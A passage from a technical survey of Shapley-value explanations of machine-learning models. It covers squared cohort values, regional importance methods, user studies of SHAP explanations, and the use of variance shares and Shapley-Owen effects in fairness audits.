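The last term is the same for every group of inputs, so it drops out of the Shapley values. The middle row is therefore always halfway between the other two, and any other mixture of those two with weights that sum to 1 also has the right averages. Another split with the right averages gives each input its global share (here 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3) of every case's squared distance. The resulting amounts are never negative, but they only show how far a case's prediction is from the average.

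An analyst who wants local shares must therefore choose the game for other reasons, and the choice can change the shares a great deal. X₃ has by far the lowest share in the first row and ties for the highest in the third, both because it lowers the prediction from 3 to 1. This brings the prediction closer to the average, which reduces X₃'s share in the first row, and closer to the true output, which increases its share in the third.

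### What the share tells the person concerned

Squaring removes the direction of an input's effect. Reversing the signs of X₁ and X₂ in the example gives the case (−2, −1, −1), with a prediction of −1. All the best predictions change sign, so their squares stay the same, and so do the shares of 10/3, 1/3 and −8/3. The SHAP values, however, change from 2, 0 and −1 to −2, 0 and 1, which shows that X₁ raised the first prediction and lowered the second. Someone turned down for a loan would want to know whether an input raised or lowered their prediction.

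It is sometimes possible to guess whether an input raised or lowered a prediction. If the prediction is below the average and the input has a large positive share, the input probably lowered it. In the appendix to *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler report that, in their Titanic data, the squared shares have the opposite signs to the plain values whenever a prediction is below average. But this is not a general rule. With a low flow and a low dyke, the damage is below average, but the dyke's SHAP value and squared share are both +0.5.

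A negative share is safer to interpret as a movement back toward the average than as a sign that the input lowered the prediction. Mase, Owen and Seiler, who call negative shares "counter-intuitive", interpret them the second way. But in the reversed case, X₃ has a share of −8/3 even though its SHAP value of +1 means it raised the prediction.

The shares are also hard to interpret because they are in squared units. If a credit score is 20 points below average, the shares sum to 400 squared points, and a share of 300 does not correspond to any number of points on the score.

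A squared distance is more suitable for explaining why a case is unusual, because direction matters less when a value can be unusual by being too high or too low. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) uses the Shapley value to divide a case's squared Mahalanobis distance among its variables. The Mahalanobis distance is the case's distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for how much the variables vary and how strongly they are correlated. Squared cohort values can likewise help an analyst find the cases behind a large variance share, but they are less suitable for telling a person why a score is low.

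### Titanic passengers and Boston house prices

In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler tested the method on 1,045 Titanic passengers with complete records. They fitted a logistic regression to predict each passenger's probability of survival from class, sex, age, fare and two counts of relatives on board. Two passengers counted as similar in age or fare if they differed by less than a tenth of the variable's range, and in the other inputs only if they matched exactly. Sex had the largest Shapley effect, followed by class and fare.

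For passengers ranked roughly 400th to 600th by predicted survival, whose predictions were below average, the plain cohort values were negative for sex and positive for class. Many of these passengers were men travelling outside the lowest class. This description depends on the signs of the plain values, because the squared values would show only that sex moved these predictions away from the average and class moved them back.

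Mase, Owen and Seiler compared the results with baseline Shapley, which starts from a single reference case, replaces its inputs with the target's one at a time, and runs the model on each mixture. They also used every passenger as the reference case in turn. The squared version of that method gave importances nearly twice as large as the Shapley effects, because it squares the differences between pairs of predictions, and those squares average twice the variance (section 4).

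The methods disagreed more sharply on house prices in the Boston area. Mase, Owen and Seiler fitted a model made of many decision trees to data covering 506 areas and 13 inputs. For area 205, the model predicted a price of 28.38, compared with 13.43 for a reference case with average inputs. Baseline Shapley ranked the crime rate first and gave large values to the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. The cohort method ranked the crime rate among the least important inputs, and its top three were the number of rooms, the share of land zoned for large lots and the share of lower-status residents.

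Mase, Owen and Seiler attribute the reversal mainly to an artificial case. In the real data, no area has both a high crime rate and a lot of land zoned for large lots. Baseline Shapley still used the model's prediction for a mixture of the two cases that was unlike any real area. The predicted price was 14.17, close to the reference case's price. They consider this prediction unreliable and think it produced the crime rate's large value. Mixing inputs from these data often creates unrealistic cases. When they drew each input separately, only about 13% of the cases resembled a real area on all the inputs, compared with over 90% of real areas held out for testing. For the Titanic data, 86% of the artificial cases met the same standard.

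The crime rate's cohort value is also low because narrowing the cohort to areas with a similar crime rate removes fewer areas than narrowing it by number of rooms, so it changes the average less. An input can therefore get a low cohort value because the target's value is common, even if a different value would change the prediction a lot. Large lots got a high cohort value, although the model hardly uses that input, because areas with large lots tend to have fewer lower-status residents, which the model does use.

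### An insurance portfolio

Borgonovo and colleagues place the squared cohort value function in a hierarchy. At the local end, the value function compares two particular cases, as in baseline Shapley. At the global end, it is explained variance. At a level in between, which they call "glocal", it compares one case with a whole distribution. SHAP values and squared cohort values both belong to this level, though Fumagalli and colleagues class SHAP values as local. The levels are connected; for example, averaging the two-case comparison over reference cases gives interventional SHAP values.

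One illustration of the hierarchy uses data on the health-insurance premiums of 986 policyholders. The ten inputs are age, height, weight, diabetes, blood pressure problems, transplants, chronic diseases, allergies, a family history of cancer and the number of major surgeries. A small neural network predicted the premiums with an R² of 0.93 on the training data and 0.80 on the test data.

| Comparison | Main results |
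|---|---|
| Highest and lowest premium at the same age | Transplants matter most above age 30, and weight comes second above 50 |
| Each policyholder and an average one | Age lowers premiums below 30 and raises them above 50; transplants raise them |
| Squared cohort values | Age dominates below 30; transplants and chronic diseases lead between 30 and 40 |
| Shapley effects, all policyholders | Age is the most important input |
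| Shapley effects, ages 30 to 40 | Transplants are the most important input |

Borgonovo and colleagues note that the comparison with an average policyholder shows whether an input raises or lowers the premium, while the squared cohort values do not.

The input with the largest share changes between the last two rows, but age varies much less among people between 30 and 40, which alone would usually lower its share (section 5). Shapley effects recomputed within a group explain why its cases differ from each other, whereas the average of the squared cohort values explains why they differ from the overall average. In the flood simulator, the squared values for the two high-flow cases average 5.5 for the flow and 2.5 for the dyke. The Shapley effects within those two cases are 0 for the flow and 4 for the dyke, because the flow no longer varies. In the insurance data, the squared cohort values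 for people between 30 and 40 also rank transplants joint first with chronic diseases, so the narrower age range alone does not explain the finding.

Interactions also differ between levels. Borgonovo and colleagues measure an interaction by how much more two inputs add together than separately, averaged over the groups of other inputs they can join. In a comparison with an average policyholder, being over 50 and having had at least two surgeries had the largest joint effect of any pair, and it raised the premium. For the variance, age and the number of surgeries had a strongly negative interaction, which means they provide much of the same information. Both results can be true because the first concerns the size of the premium and the second how well the inputs predict it.

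Borgonovo and colleagues suggest the comparison between two policyholders for the customer, because it can show whether the premium depends on something the customer considers unfair or something the customer can change, such as weight. The regulator can use results for the whole portfolio to look for signs of discrimination, such as race or gender being important, although these data include neither. The insurer can compare portfolios, design contracts for particular groups, or merge price classes by dropping the least important input.

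The variance shares are mainly useful to the regulator and the insurer, who deal with many policyholders at once. The customer's explanation comes from a value function that keeps the direction of each effect. But the customer can't tell from a large value for weight how much the premium would fall after losing ten kilograms, because the value comes from a comparison with a particular other person. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that no single strategy suits every analysis and advise starting from the goal of the analysis.

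### Variance close to one case

Another way to give a case its own variance shares is to vary the inputs only slightly around it. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) adds independent Gaussian noise to the case's inputs. The variance of the noise on each input is a small multiple of that input's variance in the training data. The method then fixes groups of inputs at their actual values, which reduces the output's variance, and uses the Shapley formula to divide this reduction among the inputs.

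At (2, 1, −1) in the running example, with a noise variance of 0.01 for each input, the local variance is 0.0604. X₁ gets 0.0100 of it, X₂ gets 0.0102 and X₃ gets 0.0402. X₃ gets two thirds because the output here changes by about 2 units per unit of X₃ but only 1 unit per unit of X₁ or X₂, and variance depends on the squares of these rates.

These shares do not average to the Shapley effects. For very small noise, the average amounts credited to the three inputs over all cases are in the ratio 1 to 5 to 4, the same as their total indices, while their Shapley effects are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 2. The method resembles the local sensitivity in section 1. In the switch function from section 6, if the noise is too small to change the switch, neither the switch nor an input in the unused formula gets any credit.

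The method also deliberately discards the direction of an input's effect. Gajewski and colleagues prove that squaring is the only way to measure the output's deviations from its local mean that meets their conditions. One of those conditions is that positive and negative deviations count equally. The proof supports using variance for someone who accepts this condition, but anyone who wants to know whether an input raised or lowered the output has reason to reject it.

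### Importance within regions

Amoukou and Brunel object that SHAP values can credit inputs that a prediction does not use (section 6). Their alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), computes global importance within groups of cases where the model behaves similarly. It uses leave-one-out importance rather than Shapley effects. An input's leave-one-out importance is the accuracy lost when the analyst fits a model without it. This equals the input's total index if the output has no random noise, accuracy is measured by squared error, and the fitted models are the best possible.

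The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit one model with all the inputs and another without each input in turn.
2. For every case, list how much worse the prediction becomes without each input.
3. Sort the cases into clusters with similar lists.
4. Assign a new case to the cluster whose members are closest to it in their inputs, and report that cluster's average list as the explanation.

The main idea is to cluster the lists rather than the inputs. Take the switch function from section 6, which is X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is negative and X₃ + X₄ when it is positive, with all inputs uniform between −1 and 1. When X₆ is negative, leaving out X₁, X₂ or X₆ increases the squared error by 1/3 on average, and leaving out any other input makes no difference. When X₆ is positive, the same is true of X₃, X₄ and X₆, so the lists separate the two formulas. X₆ gets credit in both regions because the model fitted without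 it has no information about which formula applies. The credits in each region sum to 1, but the output's variance there is 2/3, so the credits are not shares of the variance.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one linear region, its importances do not depend on the coefficients in other regions. They tested the method on this function and two more complicated ones, one with squares and square roots and one with products of inputs. Leaving out the inputs that define the regions, they counted for each case how many of the k inputs in the active formula were among a method's top k. The comparison included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the function near the case.

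| Method | Linear formulas | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Leave-one-out over all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The gap between the first two rows shows that finding the regions is the hard part, especially for the function with products.

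The 41% score for SHAP values is difficult to explain. In the linear test function, the exact SHAP values are 0.75 times the input's value for the two inputs in use and 0.25 times its value for the two in the other formula. With uniform inputs, the top two would then include about 80% of the inputs in use. The low score may therefore come partly from how the experiment estimated or ranked the SHAP values, as well as from the flaw that Amoukou and Brunel identify. That flaw is real, since exact SHAP values would still miss about a fifth of the inputs in use, but R-LOCO's advantage on this function is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

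The test also favours R-LOCO because it counts an input as important whenever the active formula uses it, whatever the input's value in that case. R-LOCO gives every case in a cluster the same explanation, so X₁ gets the same credit whether it is 1 or 0.01, even though at 0.01 it contributes almost nothing to the prediction. SHAP values reflect the difference in contribution.

Amoukou and Brunel also tested the method on real data about diabetes and California house prices. They set the inputs ranked most or least important to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the house prices, it was best at finding the three most important inputs, but another regional method was slightly better at finding the next ones.

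R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so like cohort Shapley it can work without access to the model. But leave-one-out importance gives little credit to either of two highly correlated inputs, because the model fitted without one can use the other. R-LOCO also doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered a prediction, because it measures increases in error. Amoukou and Brunel give an example where the missing direction affects the clustering too. Their function equals X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. The increases in squared error are the same in both regions, so the clustering cannot separate the regions. Amoukou and Brunel address this by adding the signed changes in the prediction to each case's list.

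## Testing the attribution against what people want from an explanation

Besides the mathematical objections in sections 3, 5 and 6, Kumar and colleagues argue that even a correctly computed Shapley value doesn't give people what they want from an explanation. Their argument is about explanations of single predictions. They mention dividing variance in one sentence, which credits Owen and Prieur with applying the Shapley value to sensitivity analysis.

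A 2018 paper by Selbst and Barocas provides three purposes by which to judge explanations. An explanation can respect the dignity of the person a decision affects, show that person how to get a different result, or help others decide whether the model's rules are justifiable. Variance shares and SHAP values can be judged by the same purposes.

### Why this prediction rather than another

It is hard to measure whether an explanation respects someone, so Kumar and colleagues ask what people accept as a good explanation, relying on Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences. One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they have in mind.

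SHAP values compare a prediction with the average prediction, which may not be the comparison a person wants. Suppose a model outputs 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refused one, and approves 60% of applicants. The average is 0.6, which no applicant can receive. Someone who was refused wants to know why the output was 0 rather than 1. Kumar and colleagues argue more generally that there may be no case with the average prediction, so nobody who understands the situation would expect that prediction.

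Variance shares are even less relevant to the applicant's question. The variance is half the average squared difference between the outputs for two cases drawn at random (section 4), so a variance share describes differences among all cases and gives no special weight to the applicant's own.

The flood simulator from section 1 shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose a town has a low dyke, the flow is high, and the damage is 6.

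| Comparison | Flow | Dyke |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with one another (variance shares) | 75% | 25% |
| This case with the average damage of 2 (SHAP values) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| This case with a town that had the same flow but a high dyke, and damage of 2 | 0 | 4 |
| This case with the same town in a year of low flow, and no damage | 6 | 0 |

Every row is a correct Shapley division, but a resident who is thinking of the neighbouring town wants the third row. The first two would mislead that resident because they both rank the flow first.

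Defenders of SHAP values can fairly reply that the analyst can choose reference cases that match the person's question (section 6). But the analyst first has to find out what the person has in mind, and usually has to run the model on artificial combinations of inputs. Narrowing the group of cases does not make variance shares answer the person's question, because they still describe how the cases in the group differ from each other (section 7) rather than how one particular case differs from another.

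Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over orders. Each step in an order contrasts knowing a group of inputs with knowing one more. The Shapley value averages all these contrasts, whereas people select the few that matter to them. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an example that Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When it has both, neither mutation is necessary for the long wings, but the temperature is. People therefore prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, and Kumar and colleagues argue that this conflicts with dividing the credit among the temperature and both mutations.

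The conflict is smaller than it sounds. If we compare the beetle with one that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6, because the mutations duplicate each other as B and C did in section 3. The temperature therefore ranks first, as people would want. If the other beetle has both mutations and differs only in temperature, the temperature gets all the credit.

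The default comparisons do worse. Suppose 99% of beetles live at the right temperature, and each mutation occurs independently in half of them. Temperature then accounts for less than 4% of the variance in whether beetles have long wings. For a long-winged beetle, the SHAP value for temperature is also less than 4% of the difference between its prediction and the average. Both methods give little credit to a condition that almost every case meets, even when the outcome could not occur without it.

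### What to change to get a different result

For the second purpose, Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²,

where the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the SHAP value of the input is 2. This person has an above-average x and a positive attribution, and might conclude that raising x further would raise the score. In fact 2 is the highest possible score, and any change to x would lower it.

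Other cases show that the SHAP value contains no information about which way to move.

| x | Prediction | SHAP value | Share of variance | Small change that raises the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | 100% | Raise x |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | Raise x |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | Lower x |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 100% | Lower x |

The people at −1 and 3 have the same SHAP value but need to move in opposite directions.

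The variance of f is 6, and the only input accounts for all of it, whatever the person's value of x. This share doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower x, so it can't suggest the wrong direction. With several inputs, however, a variance share can lead someone to change the wrong one, such as an input in the unused formula of the switch function from section 6.

Choosing a better reference case does not fully solve the problem for SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues point out that changing one input to match a more successful person is only one of the contrasts that the Shapley value averages. In the running example, f = X₁ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃, suppose the person is the case (2, 1, −1), with a prediction of 1, and the reference is (2, 2, 1), with a prediction of 8. The Shapley value divides the gap of −7 into 0 for X₁, −1 for X₂ and −6 for X₃. Raising only X₂ from 1 to 2 lowers the person's prediction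 from 1 to 0, because X₃ is still negative, although one might read X₂'s attribution of −1 as a promised gain of one point. Raising X₃ to 1 first gains 4 points, and raising X₂ then gains another 3.

A method that searches directly for input changes that would improve the outcome is more useful than Shapley values to someone who wants to act. Kumar and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar case with a better outcome, and a variant that considers only inputs the person can change.

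Mase and colleagues acknowledge that such counterfactuals seem to address the question of interest directly. They do not use them because many different changes might have reversed a decision, each giving an equally plausible explanation, and considering all of them brings in unlikely or impossible combinations of inputs. This argument is strong when the question is why the decision was made, but weaker when the question is what to do next, since someone trying to qualify for a loan may be glad to have several options.

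Counterfactuals have some experimental support. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to see no explanation, importance scores for the inputs, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges of values. Only the ranges produced statistically significant gains over no explanation in both understanding of the model and demonstrated trust. This suggests that the form of a counterfactual also matters, but showing that ranges are better than importance scores would require comparing the two directly.

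### Judging whether a model is acceptable

According to Kumar and colleagues, people use Shapley explanations mainly for the third purpose, judging a model. They list questions a data scientist might have: whether someone made an error in processing an input, whether the model relies on accidental correlations, whether it is biased, and whether dropping an input would make it more accurate. They accept that Shapley values can prompt a data scientist to investigate these questions, but doubt that the values can be used to answer any of them directly.

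They also worry that people see what they expect in an explanation. In fieldwork at a company, Passi and Jackson found that managers called a model useful as soon as they saw that its most heavily weighted inputs matched their business intuitions. Those weights described the whole model rather than one prediction, as variance shares do, so a list of variance shares could invite the same reaction.

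The best-known evidence comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020). They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted six such problems in a data set on incomes and a model trained on it. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the model, five using the SHAP software package and six using a generalized additive model, which predicts by adding up separate curves, one for each input.

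Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38. This produced a conspicuous spike in the plots, but only four participants questioned it. Only three noticed that two inputs recorded education, a duplication that can split the credit between them. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and some used the plots to rationalize the oddities.

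Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model ready for deployment. Those who used SHAP read the plots less accurately than those who used the additive model.

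Few participants could say what the scores meant. Across both tools, 5.6% accurately described the score in explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the ranking over the whole model. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a general grasp of a plot is hard to separate from a deeper understanding of its scores, so these figures may be too low. Still, they give little reason to expect scores for the whole model to be easier to understand than scores for a single prediction.

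Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP values help people check if a model's positive predictions are correct. In their first experiment, 102 students judged ten predictions of high income. They saw each case twice, first with only the input values and the model's confidence, then with SHAP values as well. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them. A further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. In a separate set of cases, SHAP values did not meaningfully change the mental effort students reported.

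A second experiment, with 57 participants and predictions of students' grades, also found no significant difference. It is less informative because its confidence interval included effects ranging from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them. The explanations did influence what participants thought about. In one case, 11 of 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the student's absences, compared with 2 of 20 who did not see the values.

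SHAP values divide the model's output among its inputs whether or not that output is correct (section 5), so it isn't surprising that they failed to improve accuracy in this task. They help a person catch an error only if that person knows the subject well enough to see that an attribution makes no sense. The income experiment used five familiar inputs, so an explanation could add little.

### Newer user studies

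*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey which found that user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results. This may be partly because the studies set different tasks. Some ask people to make a correct decision, as Weerts and colleagues did, while others ask them to predict what the model will do.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied the decisions of 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and health. Each review came with one of eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation, in random order. The versions were displayed the same way and differed only in how they handled unknown inputs. The table gives odds ratios for four of the versions. For accuracy and confidence,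 a ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation; for clarity, it means the average over all explanations.

| How the method fills in unknown inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the known inputs (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Together, ignoring the known inputs (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each one separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
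| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight versions changed accuracy significantly, but several made people more confident, the conditional version most of all. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reasonably warn that this could lead people to rely too much on the model, although greater confidence is not direct evidence that people followed bad advice more often. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the conditional version, the data are compatible with odds ratios from about 0.7 to 1.4, so it could still moderately improve or reduce accuracy.

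The choice between conditional and interventional values (section 3) therefore had no detectable effect on decisions in this study. The usual technical tests of explanations didn't predict people's reactions either. People were less confident with explanations that gave most of the credit to a few inputs, which designers often assume are easier to follow. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) says it is largely untested whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model better.

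SHAP values do better when people have to predict the model's output. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which such explanations significantly improved people's predictions. In a larger study, reported in *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) randomly assigned 335 people to see no explanation, importance scores, or signed attributions for models with five inputs and two possible outputs. Depending on the data set, the attributions came from SHAP or LIME (section 7). The importance scores were the same attributions with every negative value replaced by zero, so comparing the two groups also helps show what people lose when scores have no sign.

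When participants could see the explanations during the test, those with signed attributions did significantly better than those without explanations, and slightly better than those with importance scores. Participants who had practised with either kind of explanation also did better than the others when they no longer had one, which suggests they had learned something about the model.

The larger difference was in how people reasoned. In an earlier study with 20 students, everyone who saw signed attributions weighed the positive ones against the negative ones. People who saw importance scores used three strategies, including one in which they ignored the input values and looked for patterns in the scores alone. In the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated that in between 22% and 35% of sessions with importance scores, people followed a strategy that did not use the scores.

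This is relevant to variance shares and squared cohort values, which also hide whether an input raised or lowered a prediction. The comparison is not exact, because importance scores in this study describe one case and show which inputs support the prediction, so they contain more information about direction than a variance share does. The test also favours signed attributions, because SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average. Someone can add them up to get the answer without understanding how the inputs produce it.

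Two other studies from 2026 had no control group that worked without explanations. In one, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on data about Titanic passengers. On ten questions afterward, novices averaged 80.9% correct and experts 74.2%, with similar confidence. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to novices studying every plot while experts skimmed, but with so few participants it could also be chance.

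*MorphoSHAP* (2026) tests explanations of image classifiers by showing 43 people only the parts of an image that a method marks as important. They identified the object 89.7% of the time with the paper's own Shapley-based method and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, which highlights pixels. But they chose the Shapley-based method as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. People may therefore prefer an explanation that doesn't help them identify the object any better.

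No participants in the user studies described here saw Shapley effects or other shares of variance. The case for using them in explanations therefore relies on argument, without evidence about how people interpret them.

### Auditing a decision rule

The argument is strongest when the question is about a rule rather than a person. A regulator who asks how much a lender's decisions depend on gender has no single applicant in mind, so the regulator needs a measure that covers all applicants. In the insurance study from section 7, the regulator and the insurer had uses for such measures that the customer did not have.

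A variance share can also reveal a dependence that averages hide. Suppose a model approves applicants who are either women or members of an ethnic minority, but not both. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each gender belong to the minority. Men and women then have the same approval rate, and so do the two ethnic groups. The average SHAP value of gender is zero among both women and men. But gender and ethnicity each have a Shapley effect of half the variance, because together they determine every decision.

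Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, bases a definition of fairness on this property. Ruess motivates it with a lawsuit discussed by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. The court dismissed a claim of discrimination against Black women because the employer had hired women, even though all the women hired in that period were white. An auditor who checks gender and race separately can miss this kind of discrimination.

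Ruess's auditor chooses the sensitive inputs, or groups of inputs, and sets an upper limit on the variance that each may account for. For single inputs, the measure is the Shapley effect. For a pair, it is the Shapley-Owen effect, named after Guillermo Owen, which averages

val(u ∪ {i, j}) − val(u ∪ {i}) − val(u ∪ {j}) + val(u)

over the groups u of other inputs, with equal total weight for each group size. This is the extra variance that the two inputs explain jointly, beyond what each adds separately. In the approval example there are no other inputs, so the Shapley-Owen effect of the pair is the whole variance.

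The Shapley-Owen effect of a pair of inputs is easy to misread, as an example from Ruess shows. The classifier is the one from section 6, whose output equals the second input when the first is 1 and the third input when the first is 0. The Shapley effects of the three inputs are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% of the variance. (Ruess gives half the correct amount for the first input, so the printed effects do not add up to the variance.) The Shapley-Owen effect of the second and third inputs is zero, and Ruess concludes that the decision may be called "completely unbiased" with respect to the pair.

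That conclusion is wrong. If the second input is gender and the third is ethnicity, the model decides every case by one or the other. Together they explain half of the variance, and once the first input is known, they account for all of it. The zero means only that the two inputs have no joint effect beyond their separate ones. An auditor who wants to limit the influence of a group of inputs should therefore limit the group's total index, and use the Shapley-Owen effect to find out whether the inputs act in combination.

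Ruess also considers requiring two sensitive inputs to have nearly equal effects. This rule alone is too weak, because gender and ethnicity have equal effects in the approval example even though they fully determine the outcome. Ruess then argues that Shapley-Owen effects are the only fair measure for anyone who accepts the axioms. But the axioms determine only how to divide a value function, and they don't establish that explained variance is the right value function for fairness.

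*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) treats each definition of fairness as a choice of sensitivity measure. For example, demographic parity requires the same average prediction in every group or, equivalently, that group membership explain none of the variance on its own. The approval example meets this requirement exactly, so an auditor who finds it unfair must want a stricter definition.

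Other definitions compare a model's errors across groups, which requires real outcomes as well as predictions. For these, Mase and colleagues apply cohort Shapley values to the errors. In the COMPAS data from section 7, they coded a wrong prediction of reoffending as 1 and everything else as 0. The average cohort Shapley value for race was 0.022 for Black defendants and −0.033 for white defendants, so learning that a defendant was Black raised the expected rate of such errors.

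Even so, Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. Including a variable missing from the data could change the size or even the sign of these values. Definitions of fairness can also conflict. The two groups reoffended at different rates, so a tool whose predictions of reoffending were equally reliable for both groups could not also have had the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

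A limit on variance shares has another weakness, which matters most for small groups. If a fraction q of applicants belong to a group, and their approval rate differs from everyone else's by Δ, group membership on its own explains a variance of

q(1 − q)Δ².

This amount shrinks as the group gets smaller, however badly the model treats its members. Suppose 2% of applicants belong to a minority and the model refuses all of them, while it approves half of the others based on another, independent input. The Shapley effect of group membership is then about 3% of the variance, which could easily fall below an auditor's limit. If the group made up half of the applicants and the model made decisions in the same way, the effect would be 50%.

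The SHAP values are much harder to overlook. For a member of the 2% minority whom the model would otherwise have approved, group membership gets −0.735 and the other input gets +0.245, on a scale where 1 means approval. An auditor who looks only at variance shares could pass this rule, so the audit should also compare the groups' approval rates or their average signed SHAP values.
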